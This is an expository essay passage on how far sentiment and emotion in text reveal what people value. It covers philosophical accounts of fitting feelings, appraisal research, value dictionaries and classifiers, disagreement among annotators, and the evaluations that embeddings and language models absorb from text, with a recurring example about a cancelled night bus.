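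Sympathy can also mislead people with decent principles. In another of Bennett's examples, a sick and frightened child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to a doctor. Her sympathy makes her want to keep hold of him, but doing so might be wrong.

### Disowned feelings and calm commitments

People can have a strong feeling and reject what it seems to imply. In the interview with Scarantino, D'Arms describes a gay teenager who has become convinced that his orientation is no worse than any other but still feels deeply ashamed because his family and society condemn it. A program that analyzed his diary might correctly detect shame. If it then inferred that he values heterosexuality, it would attribute to him a view he has worked to reject.

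A feeling can also have a cause that has nothing to do with the person's values. In one set of experiments, psychologists used hypnosis to make people feel disgust when they read an ordinary word, and some then judged the behaviour in stories containing that word more harshly. Jones (2006) argues that an emotion alone is not a moral judgement, because genuine moral judgements respond to reasons. If the participants understood moral concepts, they would withdraw their judgement once they learned that hypnotic disgust fully explained it. The night-bus resident could be tested in a similar way. If they learn that they were furious mainly because they had not slept, they may still think the cut was unfair, or they may stop caring and delete the post.

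Some commitments produce very little feeling. Suppose a retired bookkeeper has helped pay for the night bus for twenty years and writes to the council each January, "I enclose my usual contribution to the night service." The sentence is close to neutral, but it is better evidence of a lasting commitment than a furious post about the bus from someone who loses interest within days.

Hume distinguished how violent a passion is from how strongly it influences conduct. A calm passion, such as a settled concern for one's long-term good, can govern a person's conduct while causing so little disturbance that people mistake it for reason. A violent passion can occupy someone's mind for an hour without changing what they do. So although Hume based morality on sentiment, he would have rejected emotional intensity as a measure of how much something matters to a person.

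### How values produce emotions

Psychologists explain the relationship between values and emotions with appraisal theories. An appraisal is a person's assessment, often very quick, of what an event means for the things they care about. *From values to emotions* (Conte, Hahnel and Brosch, 2023) uses Richard Lazarus's version, which divides appraisal into two parts, one about what is at stake and the other about responsibility and the prospects of coping. The table applies this version to the night bus.

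| What the person assesses | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the event matters to their goals | How intense the emotion is | The resident has no other way home |
| Whether it helps or harms those goals | Whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant | The cut makes the journey harder |
| Which goal is involved | Which emotion it is | Protecting oneself may lead to anger, breaking a moral standard to guilt |
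| Who is responsible | Which emotion it is | Blaming the council may lead to anger, blaming oneself to guilt |
| Whether they can cope, and what they expect next | How the emotion develops | A resident who expects the bus to return may calm down |

Theorists of values and emotions had long assumed that events affecting people's values arouse their emotions. Conte and colleagues found little direct evidence for this, so they ran three experiments on biospheric values, which concern the welfare of nature. Participants encountered positive and negative material about nature and climate change, such as an unspoilt landscape or a polluted beach. The researchers asked them how strong their emotional responses were and, in the first experiment, also recorded skin conductance, which rises slightly when people sweat.

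People with stronger biospheric values responded more intensely to both the positive and the negative material. In the second and third experiments, the main link between values and emotions was people's assessment of what was at stake. These results support the idea that feelings carry information about values. They also show that valence summarizes that information poorly, because the same value intensified both pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

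But these experiments, like Schwartz's theory, go from values to feelings, and a feeling can be weak evidence of a value even when the value strongly predicts the feeling. Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 residents hold fairness as a leading value, and that the cut angers 60 per cent of them, or 120 people. It also angers 30 per cent of the other 800, or 240 people, for reasons such as inconvenience or lost trade. Residents who hold fairness as a leading value are then twice as likely as the others to be angry, yet they make up only 120 of the 360 angry residents, or one in three.

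Intensity is ambiguous as well. In a deliberately simple model, the strength of a feeling is

F = w × s

where w is how important a value is to the person and s is how much of it seems to be at stake, both from 0 to 1. Someone for whom safety is very important (w = 0.9) but who sees only a small threat (s = 0.2) has a feeling of 0.18. So does someone for whom safety matters much less (w = 0.3) and who sees a serious threat (s = 0.6). The model also shows why secure values are quiet. When nothing is at stake, s is zero and there is no feeling, however large w is. The retired bookkeeper may write calmly because the bus has never been in danger.

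Conte and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by showing everyone in an experiment comparable material, so that differences in feeling could reflect differences in values, and by separately asking people about their values. People posting online react to different events that affect their lives differently, and researchers usually haven't asked them about their values. A researcher could copy part of the experiment by comparing posts about a single event from people it affects in similar ways, such as residents of one street who lost the same bus route. Angrier posts would then be better evidence of stronger concern, although people would still differ in how they write and whom they blame.

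Pál-Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement* that emotions express people's cares, concerns and commitments rather than represent value in the world. On this account, feelings are relevant to what researchers using sentiment analysis usually want to know, which is what the writer of a post cares about. But on his view, deciding whether an emotion is fitting requires considering everything that person cares about, which is far more than one post contains.

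### A feeling can fit and still be wrong to have

D'Arms and Jacobson argue that people often confuse whether a feeling fits its object with whether it is morally good to have, a mistake they call the moralistic fallacy. In the interview with Scarantino, D'Arms imagines a cutting joke at a friend's expense. A good friend should perhaps be angry rather than amused, but the joke could still be funny. Similarly, someone cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound has good reason, for the soldier's sake, not to feel disgust, but that doesn't make the wound less disgusting.

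A feeling can also be admirable or useful when it does not fit its object. Olson recounts D'Arms and Jacobson's use of a well-known example in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. They hold that guilt does not fit, because he did nothing wrong, but that people rightly admire him for feeling it. D'Arms's example of a useful feeling that does not fit is sincere amusement at a boss's weak joke.

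For a reader of texts, the resident's anger at the council therefore raises several questions:

- Does the anger fit? It does if the council treated residents unfairly. It doesn't if the bus company went bankrupt and the council could not have prevented it.
- Is it good to feel? Fitting anger may still be cruel if the resident directs it at a bus driver, or pointless if nothing can change.
- Is it the right strength? A minor change to the timetable may merit irritation but not rage.

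A program can identify anger without answering any of these questions. The answers depend on facts about the council, the company and the driver that the resident may not know or mention.

Philosophers dispute whether fit can be separated from morality. Yao, in *The Good Fit* (2023), argues that nobody can judge an emotion's fit from a morally neutral position. Fitting-attitude theorists also have to explain which reasons count towards fit without relying on the value they are trying to define. Saying that shame fits whatever is shameful, for example, would be circular. But readers can see without settling these disputes that strong anger can be unfair and that an unpleasant emotion can be an accurate response.

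### Three gaps between a feeling and a goal

The examples so far involve three different gaps, and closing one of them does not close the others.

People don't always endorse what they feel. An ashamed teenager can feel that something is wrong with him while believing that nothing is. To help tell which feelings people endorse, a researcher can ask them whether they stand by what they felt, or see whether they defend it over time.

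The principles people endorse can be wrong. Himmler endorsed his, and Huck Finn accepts the ownership of human beings, so an accurate description of their values would include terrible standards. Even people with much better principles have reason to expect mistakes in them. Bennett accepts every item in his own morality, as anyone must, but is sure that it could be improved.

Hume observed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. "Most residents endorse keeping the night bus" describes the residents. To conclude from it that the council ought to keep the bus, we need a further premise, such as that councils should do what most residents endorse. That premise is a moral claim, and no amount of text about residents' feelings can establish it.

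According to Olson, D'Arms and Jacobson argue that a human concern can give people reasons to feel and act if it is both deep, meaning impossible or very damaging to get rid of, and wide, meaning that it appears in many different commitments and tendencies. Analysing many kinds of writing might provide good evidence of width by showing how often a concern recurs. But Olson objects that fear and hostility towards outsiders may be deep and wide too. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that critical reflection can undermine some human tendencies, so Olson asks why it could not undermine the desire to retaliate, which they treat as a legitimate part of anger. A large collection of texts could show that both tendencies are widespread without showing which of them deserves weight.

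### What correcting a feeling requires

A sentimentalist can accept all these gaps and still hold that corrected feelings are the best evidence of value anyone has. People test principles against their feelings, as Owen did, and it would be strange to call a principle a value if nobody could ever care about it. If Huck ever rejects slavery, it will probably be because he lets his feeling for Jim influence his principles.

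Hume thought this correction was an ordinary part of moral judgement. People may love their own diligent servant more than Marcus Brutus, whom they know only from Roman history, but they do not conclude that the servant has the better character. They allow for closeness, much as they allow for distance when a faraway building looks small. They do this by taking a general point of view, in which they set aside their own interests and consider how a person's character affects those around them.

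For the furious resident, the correction would involve at least three steps:

1. **Learning the relevant facts.** The resident might discover that the money went to a minibus for disabled passengers, or to new furniture for the council's offices.
2. **Considering other people's positions.** They would have to imagine the cut as it affects a night-shift nurse, a disabled passenger and someone who lives beside the bus stop.
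3. **Checking what remains.** The resident might still be angry and willing to defend the anger, still angry but embarrassed by it, or no longer angry.

A tone score gives the direction of the language and perhaps its strength, but these steps also require knowing what the writer believes, whose position they have considered and how they would respond to new information. Suppose two residents post the same sentence and receive the same score. On hearing about the minibus, one says that the disabled passengers need the money more, and the other says that the council should have cut something else. Their values may differ, but no analysis of the first two posts could show this because the posts were identical.

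Averaging many people's feelings does not produce a general point of view either. Suppose a town cancels a noisy night bus. Nine residents are mildly pleased to sleep better and score 0.3 each, while a nurse who can no longer get home scores −0.8. The average is (9 × 0.3 − 0.8)/10, or 0.19, which makes the town look content, but each score still reflects one person's own position. If all ten considered both the nurse's journey and the neighbours' sleep, they might decide to restore the bus or to run a quieter one, and the average cannot predict which they would choose.

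Philosophers also disagree about what the correction should include. Lewis requires vivid imagination, Hume requires a shared point of view, and Smith requires deliberation that follows valid moral principles, such as the principle that relieving someone's pain is desirable, other things being equal. These procedures could give different results for the same person. For example, someone might imagine other people's suffering perfectly and still not care about it. That person would pass a test of imagination but fail Smith's. Anyone who uses corrected feelings as evidence therefore has to choose a procedure and defend it.

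A researcher could still make part of the correction by going back to the residents who posted about the night bus. The researcher could tell them where the money went, show them accounts from people on the other side and ask whether they stood by what they had written. From their replies, the researcher could distinguish some passing anger from considered objections, and would often learn reasons that the first posts left out.

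## How well values can be read directly from text

Asking people whether they stand by what they posted takes time and their cooperation, so many researchers have tried to identify values directly from the text instead of inferring them from sentiment. It is easy to overestimate how well this works, because researchers test these methods in two ways that measure different things.

### Dictionaries, classifiers and language models

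A value dictionary is like a sentiment lexicon, but it links each word to a value instead of a positive or negative score. *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-documented one. The researchers collected candidate words from Schwartz's questionnaires, a map of value terms and their synonyms, and a list of common words on the web. Experts assigned each word to one of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers then kept only the words that tended to occur alongside other words for the same value in at least two of four large collections of text, which left 1,068 words.

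To score an author, a program counts how often the author uses the words for each value, then subtracts the author's overall rate of value words, because Schwartz defines values by their importance relative to one another. The dictionary is designed to ignore tone, so "dangerous" and "safe" both count towards security, on the assumption that people who care about security use both words more often.

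The sentence "I'm furious that they cut the night bus again" would probably score zero on every value, since none of its words names one. If the writer added that the walk home isn't safe, the complaint would score on security.

A classifier trained on sentences labelled with values can learn to recognise the value of security in "Nobody should have to walk home alone at two in the morning", which a dictionary-based method might miss. Researchers can also prompt a language model with a list of values and short descriptions, and ask it to rate how strongly a text expresses each one.

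### Two tests that measure different things

Researchers can test whether any of these methods measures held values by comparing its scores with the author's answers to a values questionnaire, or with the author's conduct. To test whether it measures expressed values, they can compare its scores with readers' judgements of what the text expresses.

A method can pass either test and fail the other. A classifier that agreed with every reader about the union press officer's complaint could still be wrong about the officer. Conversely, the word "always" carries a little information about a writer's values, though no reader would label it as an expression of independence. *Understanding Individuals' Personal Values from Social Media Word Use* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2014) found that Reddit users who value openness to change swear more and use more words such as "always" and "never".

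### Comparing text with the author's own answers

Chen and colleagues recruited 799 Reddit users who completed Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. They collected up to 1,000 recent posts and comments from each user, with a median of about 15,500 words, and counted the words in each of LIWC's categories. They then looked for links between these counts and five broad values: the four ends of Schwartz's two axes, plus hedonism.

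No single word category had a correlation above 0.19 with any value. When the researchers combined the categories in a regression, which finds the best-fitting weight for each one, the word counts accounted for between 13.8 and 18.2 per cent of the variation in people's values. These figures probably overstate how well word counts predict values, because the researchers appear to have calculated them on the same users they fitted the weights to. With roughly 50 categories and 799 people, even meaningless counts would account for about 6 per cent of the variation (50/798).

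Chen and colleagues' other analysis is more informative because it tested programs on users who were not in their training data. When comparing a user from the top half on a value with one from the bottom half, the best programs would score the top-half user higher 56 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the value. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They concluded that word use could help rank people but could not accurately classify an individual.

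Ponizovskiy and colleagues tested their dictionary on writing by two groups of people who had completed Schwartz's longer survey. The first group wrote essays about their values and their past week. Their dictionary scores correlated with their survey scores for seven of the ten values, with coefficients between 0.12 and 0.31. The second group were Facebook users, whose updates were not specifically about values. Their scores correlated significantly for six values, with coefficients between 0.10 and 0.16.

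These correlations can be converted into the same kind of comparison. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the text puts two randomly chosen people in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. For the Facebook results this gives between 53 and 55 per cent. For the best value in the essays it gives 60 per cent, even though those authors had been asked to describe what mattered to them.

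The researchers also compared each writer's ranking of the ten values with the ranking implied by their text. Rankings always look fairly similar, because most people put benevolence high and power low. After they removed this shared pattern, the average correlation was 0.20 for the essays and 0.10 for Facebook. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people close to someone filled in the questionnaire on that person's behalf, where the equivalent correlation was 0.66.

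| Text | Method | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | LIWC categories | Portrait questionnaire | Right order in 56 to 61% of pairs |
| Essays on values and the past week | Personal Values Dictionary | Schwartz's survey | 0.12 to 0.31 for seven values |
| Facebook updates | Personal Values Dictionary | Schwartz's survey | 0.10 to 0.16 for six values |
| None | Judgement of someone close | Person's own answers | 0.66 for the distinctive ranking |

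For power, security and conformity, neither set of texts showed a significant match between the words people used and the values they held. People who used more words about security and power tended to value self-direction instead. In the essays, using more words about benevolence was linked to valuing benevolence, but more strongly to valuing conformity. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suspect that social pressure explains these results. Talking about power is frowned upon, so the people who do it may be those who don't mind standing out. Talking about kindness is expected, so it may attract people who want to fit in.

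Security is one of the most likely values behind posts about a night bus, but it is hard to infer from them. A resident who often writes about danger may be worried about safety, or may simply be outspoken.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that small correlations are still useful for comparing groups, given enough text. As with mood, this is true only if the errors are unrelated to the groups, and some of their own comparisons suggest that they are related. In surveys, women rate universalism higher than men do, but the women in their text collections used fewer universalism words. Democratic-leaning blogs referred to security and conformity more often than Republican-leaning blogs, although surveys consistently link conformity, and less consistently security, with the political right.

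In the United States, Republican manifestos contained more words about openness to change than Democratic ones, although Republican supporters tend to value openness less. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that words such as "freedom" and "liberty" can appear in defenses of an established way of life, for example in a passage about gun ownership. The dictionary would then count a conservative argument as evidence of openness.

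A method built on one community's language can also miss what another community writes. For *On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features*, Silva, Lo and Lim (2020) collected Facebook posts from 125 students in Singapore, where many people mix English with words from Chinese dialects, Malay and other languages. For example, "The question is very chim" means that the question is difficult. LIWC recognised about 34 per cent of the distinct words in the posts. Adding local words raised this only to 36 per cent, although the remainder presumably includes many names and misspellings that reveal little about values.

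### Whether the questionnaire is the weaker yardstick

These poor correlations are evidence against measuring values from text only if the questionnaires measure values accurately. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, argue that the problem lies with the questionnaires. A questionnaire makes people rate values that researchers chose in advance. Someone asked an open question might instead say "be a good mother", which is not on Schwartz's list.

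Boyd and colleagues asked 767 people online to spend at least six minutes writing about their central values and another six writing about everything they had done in the past week. The participants also completed Schwartz's survey. A program then identified themes by grouping words that tended to occur together. It found 16 in the essays on values, such as religion, honesty and work, and 27 in the essays on the past week, such as chores, family care and gaming.

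The value themes were only weakly related to the survey scores, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 where there was any link. But counting only correlations of at least 0.1, the value themes were linked to 14 of the 27 themes in what people said they had done, while the survey was linked to 6. Boyd and colleagues repeated the analysis on updates from 130,828 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had taken the survey, and again the language themes had many more links with behaviour than the survey did. They conclude that language gives a better picture of people's values than the questionnaire does.

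Language had a slight advantage because it had more themes, but this doesn't explain the result. The value themes could form 432 pairs with the behaviour themes, and the survey values could form 270. With 767 people, a correlation of 0.1 arises by chance about once in 180 pairs, so chance would produce two or three links for the value themes and one or two for the survey values.

A more serious problem is that the "behaviour" was also text, which the researchers scored by counting words in the same way. Someone who likes to write about church will probably mention it both as a value and as something they did on Sunday, while someone equally devout who writes mostly about their children may mention it in neither essay. The first person strengthens the link between the two sets of themes whether or not they attend church more often. The questionnaire has no such advantage, because ticking a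 box doesn't depend on what a person likes to write about.

On Facebook the problem is worse because the value words and the behaviour words come from the same updates. Boyd and colleagues removed words that appeared on both lists, but different words that naturally occur together remained. "Church" belongs to a value theme and "Lord" and "bless" to a behaviour theme, so the update "Lord, bless everyone at church today" counts as evidence of both a value and a matching behaviour.

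Boyd and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also gave their 767 participants a fixed list of questions about recent behaviour. They report that the answers corresponded very strongly with the essays on the past week. So the essays do reflect what people did, or at least what they say they did when asked another way. But the paper doesn't report whether the value themes predicted those fixed answers better than the survey did. That comparison would have been fairer, although it would have favoured the survey somewhat, since the behaviour measure would also have been a questionnaire.

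Boyd and colleagues' best example of the questionnaire's failure is less convincing on inspection. They report that one participant's survey scores showed no strong values, while the participant's essay scored far above average for work and growth. But the survey did show that this person rated power 1.72 points below their own average. The essay has only 84 words, so its scores of 4.76 per cent for work and 5.95 per cent for growth come from four and five words respectively. The four are evidently "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one of them in "hoping for the best", and the five are three uses of "life" and two of "live". A person reading the essay would learn a good deal about its author, but the word counts capture little of it.

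Boyd and colleagues are right that much of the evidence for questionnaires has a similar weakness, because it compares questionnaire answers with other questionnaire answers. A fair test would use a record that is neither an essay nor a questionnaire, such as purchases, attendance at events or travel. Some of the evidence that Schwartz cites for his survey, such as that on voting and consumer purchases, is closer to this. The figure of 0.66 for people close to the respondent also suggests that the survey captures something others can see, though those people filled in a questionnaire too and may partly repeat what the respondent says about themselves. Until someone runs the fair test for text, there is no good reason to prefer word counts when they disagree with the survey.

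### How far readers agree about what a text expresses

The other test compares the values a program identifies in a text with those people identify, without consulting the author. This requires people to agree reasonably well with each other, and Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) found in *Whose Values?* that they do not.

The researchers collected posts from the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 281 Americans and selected 5,211 that covered a wide range of values. Another 1,079 Americans completed training on what Schwartz's 19 values mean and passed a short test. Each then rated how strongly 30 posts expressed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6, for a total of 32,370 annotations.

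The researchers measured agreement between two readers of the same post by ranking the 19 values from strongest to weakest in each reader's ratings and correlating the rankings. They did the same with three versions of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The first had only a written instruction. The second had further training on 600 posts that readers mostly agreed about. The third combined the second's output with a reader's answers to 25 questions about other posts, chosen because they divided people most.

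| A reader's ratings compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with an instruction only | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on agreed posts | 0.294 |
| GPT-4o adapted to that reader | 0.334 |

Epstein and colleagues warn that these figures understate agreement. If one reader sees only caring in a post and another sees only tolerance, they agree that 17 of the 19 values are absent, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. If neither reader sees any values, they agree perfectly, but their correlation is undefined and the researchers have to exclude the pair. The rating procedure may have lowered agreement further. Readers first judged broad groups of values, then rated specific values only within the groups they had marked as present, so one early disagreement could affect several ratings.

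The figures are therefore better for comparing the rows of the table than for judging how much people agree in absolute terms. A simpler measure still shows considerable disagreement. On the scale from 0 to 6, a typical reader differed from the average of the others by 1.1 points per value. The gap was largest for caring and humility, at 1.6 points, and smallest for personal security, at 0.4, probably partly because few posts expressed it and most readers entered zero.

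One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Readers agreed that it expressed concern for everyone's welfare and had nothing to do with tradition. They disagreed about whether it expressed humility, though neither side was mistaken. Some took it as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a stranger's appearance.

Some of the disagreement comes from the readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both personal and societal security, how strongly a reader held the value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. A resident who worries about crime may see a plea for safety in the night-bus sentence, while a neighbour who worries about inequality sees a plea for fairness. A classifier trained on the first resident's labels would show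 widespread concern about safety in the town.

The trained version of GPT-4o matched readers' ratings more closely than the readers matched each other's. As with VADER and its raters, this is largely because it had learned an average. If each reader's ratings combine a shared view with independent personal differences, even a perfect estimate of the shared view would correlate with an individual reader's ratings at only about √0.201, or 0.45. Newer models could get closer to that limit, but they could exceed it only by predicting each reader's personal differences.

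The adapted version does that, and it had the highest agreement in the study. It would suit someone choosing posts that a particular reader will see as expressing certain values. For learning what authors value, it is a worse choice than the unadapted version, because the improvement comes entirely from knowing more about the reader.

### Nineteen values, one sentence at a time

Most research on automatic value detection uses labels that competition organisers have already settled, which hides this disagreement. The main current benchmark is the ValueEval'24 competition. Its English version has about 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, most of them machine-translated from other languages. Programs must decide which of the 19 values each sentence expresses. For example, "We need to do more to protect the environment" counts as concern for nature.

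The usual score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all 19 values, so rare values such as humility count as much as common ones. The best English entry in the competition scored about 0.28.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, raised this to 0.332, mostly by changing the rule for when a classifier reports a value. A classifier gives each value a probability and normally reports the value if the probability is above 0.5. Many values occur in fewer than 3 per cent of sentences, so their probabilities seldom get that high. Lowering the cut-off to about 0.3 raised the score of a standard classifier from 0.282 to 0.315 without changing the probabilities it produced. Combining several classifiers accounted for the rest of the improvement.

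A score of 0.33 is well above guessing. For a value that occurs in 3 per cent of sentences, labelling every sentence with that value would score about 0.06. But if precision and recall were equal, the program would still miss two-thirds of the sentences that express a typical value, and two-thirds of the sentences it labelled with that value would not express it.

Yeste and Rosso are more optimistic about a simpler task, deciding whether a sentence expresses any value at all. They call the task reliably learnable, but their classifier's F1 of about 0.73 is only slightly better than the 0.67 that a program would score by always answering "yes". About 51 per cent of the test sentences express a value, so that program would have a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 1.

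Broader categories are easier to detect. A follow-up paper, *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), grouped the values into larger opposing categories. The easiest pair, growth against self-protection, reached a macro-F1 of 0.58. But such a category may be too broad to help with the night bus, since a council would respond differently to fear of walking home than to annoyance at a broken custom.

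In both studies, small language models that can run on an ordinary graphics card did worse than the trained classifiers. The researchers deliberately left out the large commercial models, so these scores give little indication of what the best current systems could achieve. Even a much better model would be scored against labels that other readers might dispute.

Even a high score would show only that the classifier can identify which value is at issue, not what has happened to it. The original labels record whether a sentence presents a value as attained or as held back, but the scoring merges the two, so a sentence celebrating a new nature reserve and one reporting that a motorway will destroy the reserve both count as concern for nature. Even the unmerged labels wouldn't show whether the writer approves.

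### What sentiment adds

Value detectors mostly ignore tone, so sentiment might supply some of what they miss. *Taking a SEAT*, the small Dutch study, tested a similar idea. Its five readers, who hardly agreed on the values behind 50 texts about energy policy, had also labelled each text's sentiment, emotions, argument and topic. Dobrinoiu and colleagues gave these labels to a small language model to predict which values each reader had found.

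In one version, the model received a reader's labels for the text in question. In another, it also received that reader's labels for the nine most similar texts. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five readers.

| Labels given to the model | For that text only | With nine similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | – |
| Sentiment | 0.218 | 0.230 |
| Emotion | 0.219 | 0.248 |
| Argument | 0.176 | 0.240 |
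| Topic | 0.262 | 0.219 |
| All four | 0.236 | 0.351 |

Dobrinoiu and colleagues found that knowing how a reader judged a text's sentiment made almost no difference to predicting the values that reader saw in it. Sentiment was one of four kinds of label they tested. No single kind improved the predictions, but using all four with several examples clearly did. This pattern held for every reader, which is encouraging in so small a study. The improvement may partly come from sentiment working together with the other labels, but the researchers didn't check whether the other three kinds would have done as well without it.

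Both the sentiment labels and the values in the experiment also came from the person reading the text, so even a perfect result would show how someone interprets other people's writing, not what the Dutch residents themselves cared about.

For authors, the best evidence here is in Chen and colleagues' Reddit data, because LIWC counts several kinds of emotion words. Their list of word categories with a reliable link to at least one value contains none for positive emotion. It does contain anxiety, anger and sadness, but these point in different directions:

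| Words used more often | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety ("worry", "afraid") | 0.177 | 0.000 | −0.110 |
| Anger ("hate", swear words) | 0.007 | −0.113 | 0.109 |
| Sadness ("hurt", "sad") | 0.089 | −0.006 | −0.052 |

People who put pleasure high among their values used more angry words and fewer anxious ones. A sentiment score counts both as negative, so these opposite differences would mostly cancel out, leaving little evidence of hedonism. For self-transcendence, counting angry words along with anxious ones would weaken the evidence from the anxious words. Emotion words therefore provide a little evidence about values, and sorting them only into positive and negative loses some of it.

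Even individual emotions may be linked to values only indirectly. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who care about others use anxious words on Reddit because they give more advice there and so discuss other people's worries. If so, the link depends on how people use Reddit, and it might disappear in other kinds of writing, such as complaints to a bus company.

### Mentioning a value, holding it and ranking it

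The dictionaries rest on the assumption that people refer more often to the values they hold more strongly. This is plausible, and the small positive correlations give it some support, but people also mention values for many other reasons.

A reader could correctly find a value in a text and still be wrong to attribute it to the writer. A journalist writes about danger because it is the news that day, a comedian mentions tradition to mock it, and a council promises "safety" because residents want to hear the word. A teenager may write about freedom for weeks because of a school essay. Classifiers that separate speaking for a value from speaking against it, as the Reddit study by Borenstein and colleagues does, can detect the comedian's opposition to tradition but not the council's motive, because the council's words do speak for safety.

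Holding a value is also different from ranking it above others. Word frequency is a poor guide to how people rank their values because it also depends on how often each subject comes up.

A resident whose street lights keep failing might write 50 posts in a year about the dark walk home, each with one word about safety, and 5 posts about the council's budget, each with two words about fairness. A dictionary would count 50 words for security and 10 for universalism, which would suggest that security matters more to this person. Subtracting the overall rate of value words, as Ponizovskiy and colleagues do, would lower both scores equally and leave security ahead. Yet if the council could afford either new lights for this street or a bus for a poorer estate with no transport, the resident might choose the bus without hesitation.

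The posts don't show this because none of them involves a choice. A sentence such as "I'd sooner walk home in the dark than see that estate go without a bus" would be better evidence than the other 55 posts combined, because in it the resident says what they would give up. A dictionary would count at most a word or two of it. A good classifier might correctly label it with both security and concern for others, but those labels wouldn't show which the resident puts first.

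## What evaluations language models absorb from text

The value detectors described so far all depend on someone deciding what to look for, whether by listing words, labelling sentences or writing an instruction. A language model instead learns to predict missing or upcoming words in an enormous collection of text in which nobody has marked the values. It still picks up evaluations, because they help it predict. For example, after "They've cut the night bus again, which is", "annoying" is a better guess than "lovely". Researchers have looked for these evaluations in the numbers inside models and in the answers models give, and some argue that they have found something like values.

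### Flowers, insects and first names

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often a few hundred, which can be pictured as an arrow. A program adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have arrows pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

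In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used embeddings to imitate the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words. Their version, the word embedding association test, replaces reaction times with cosines. For a word w, a list A of pleasant words and a list B of unpleasant words, the score is

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

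Suppose "rose" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, so its score is the difference, 0.20. If "wasp" has averages of 0.08 and 0.24, its score is −0.16.

To compare two groups of words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, the test divides the gap between their average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

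The researchers then check whether chance could explain the gap. They shuffle the words between the two groups many times and count how often a random division produces a gap as large.

In word embeddings, flowers were more closely associated with pleasant words than insects were. The same comparison with first names showed that names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found the same racial difference using LIWC's lists of emotion words, but no clear difference between men's and women's names. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) does report a gender difference in associations with science, with words such as "brother" and "grandfather" closer to scientific words than their female counterparts were.

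*Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes the conclusion of Caliskan and her colleagues that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". Learning from such text is probably one reason the sentiment programs discussed earlier scored a sentence differently when only the name changed.

Most people would call a liking for flowers harmless and the association with names a prejudice, but the formula scores both the same way. The score also doesn't show how an association arose. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) points out that it combines attitudes people state openly with those they reveal unintentionally. Associations can also come from the events people write about. In a town's online posts, "night bus" may appear mostly near "cancelled", "late" and "drunk", because people write about the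 bus when something goes wrong. The phrase would then have a negative score even if nearly everyone wanted to keep the bus.

### A single number for sentiment

Embeddings give each word one fixed position, whereas a language model updates its internal numbers as it processes text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a model on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict each byte (roughly one character) from those before it. One of the 4,096 numbers, or units, in the model's internal state tracked sentiment. By applying a cut-off to that unit alone, the researchers correctly classified 92.3 per cent of a test set of film reviews as positive or negative. Using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9 per cent.

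The unit also influenced what the model wrote. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at its positive extreme, the model wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative extreme it wrote mostly complaints.

The model was not explicitly trained to track sentiment, but recognizing that a reviewer is unhappy makes the reviewer's next words easier to predict. In product reviews, however, a text's tone usually matches its author's opinion of the product, so the unit could have been tracking either. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model did less well on Yelp's reviews of local businesses partly because hospitality and atmosphere, which matter there, rarely come up in the product reviews the model learned from.

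Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models trained on more general text. They searched for a direction, a weighted combination of the model's internal numbers that rises with positive sentiment and falls with negative sentiment. They found one using only template reviews of the form "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it". Five methods gave similar directions. In one model, a direction found with 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives also picked out positive and negative words in a French translation of *Harry Potter*.

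The direction partly reflects context. In "You never fail", the word "fail" starts out negative and becomes positive after several layers of the model. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 examples of negation, and the sign flipped in 78 to 100 per cent of them, depending on how they found the direction.

To test whether Pythia uses the sentiment direction, researchers erased it. They used sentences from film reviews that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy began at 100 per cent. Erasing the direction reduced this to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The model therefore lost 76 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Erasing random directions changed its performance by less than 1 per cent.

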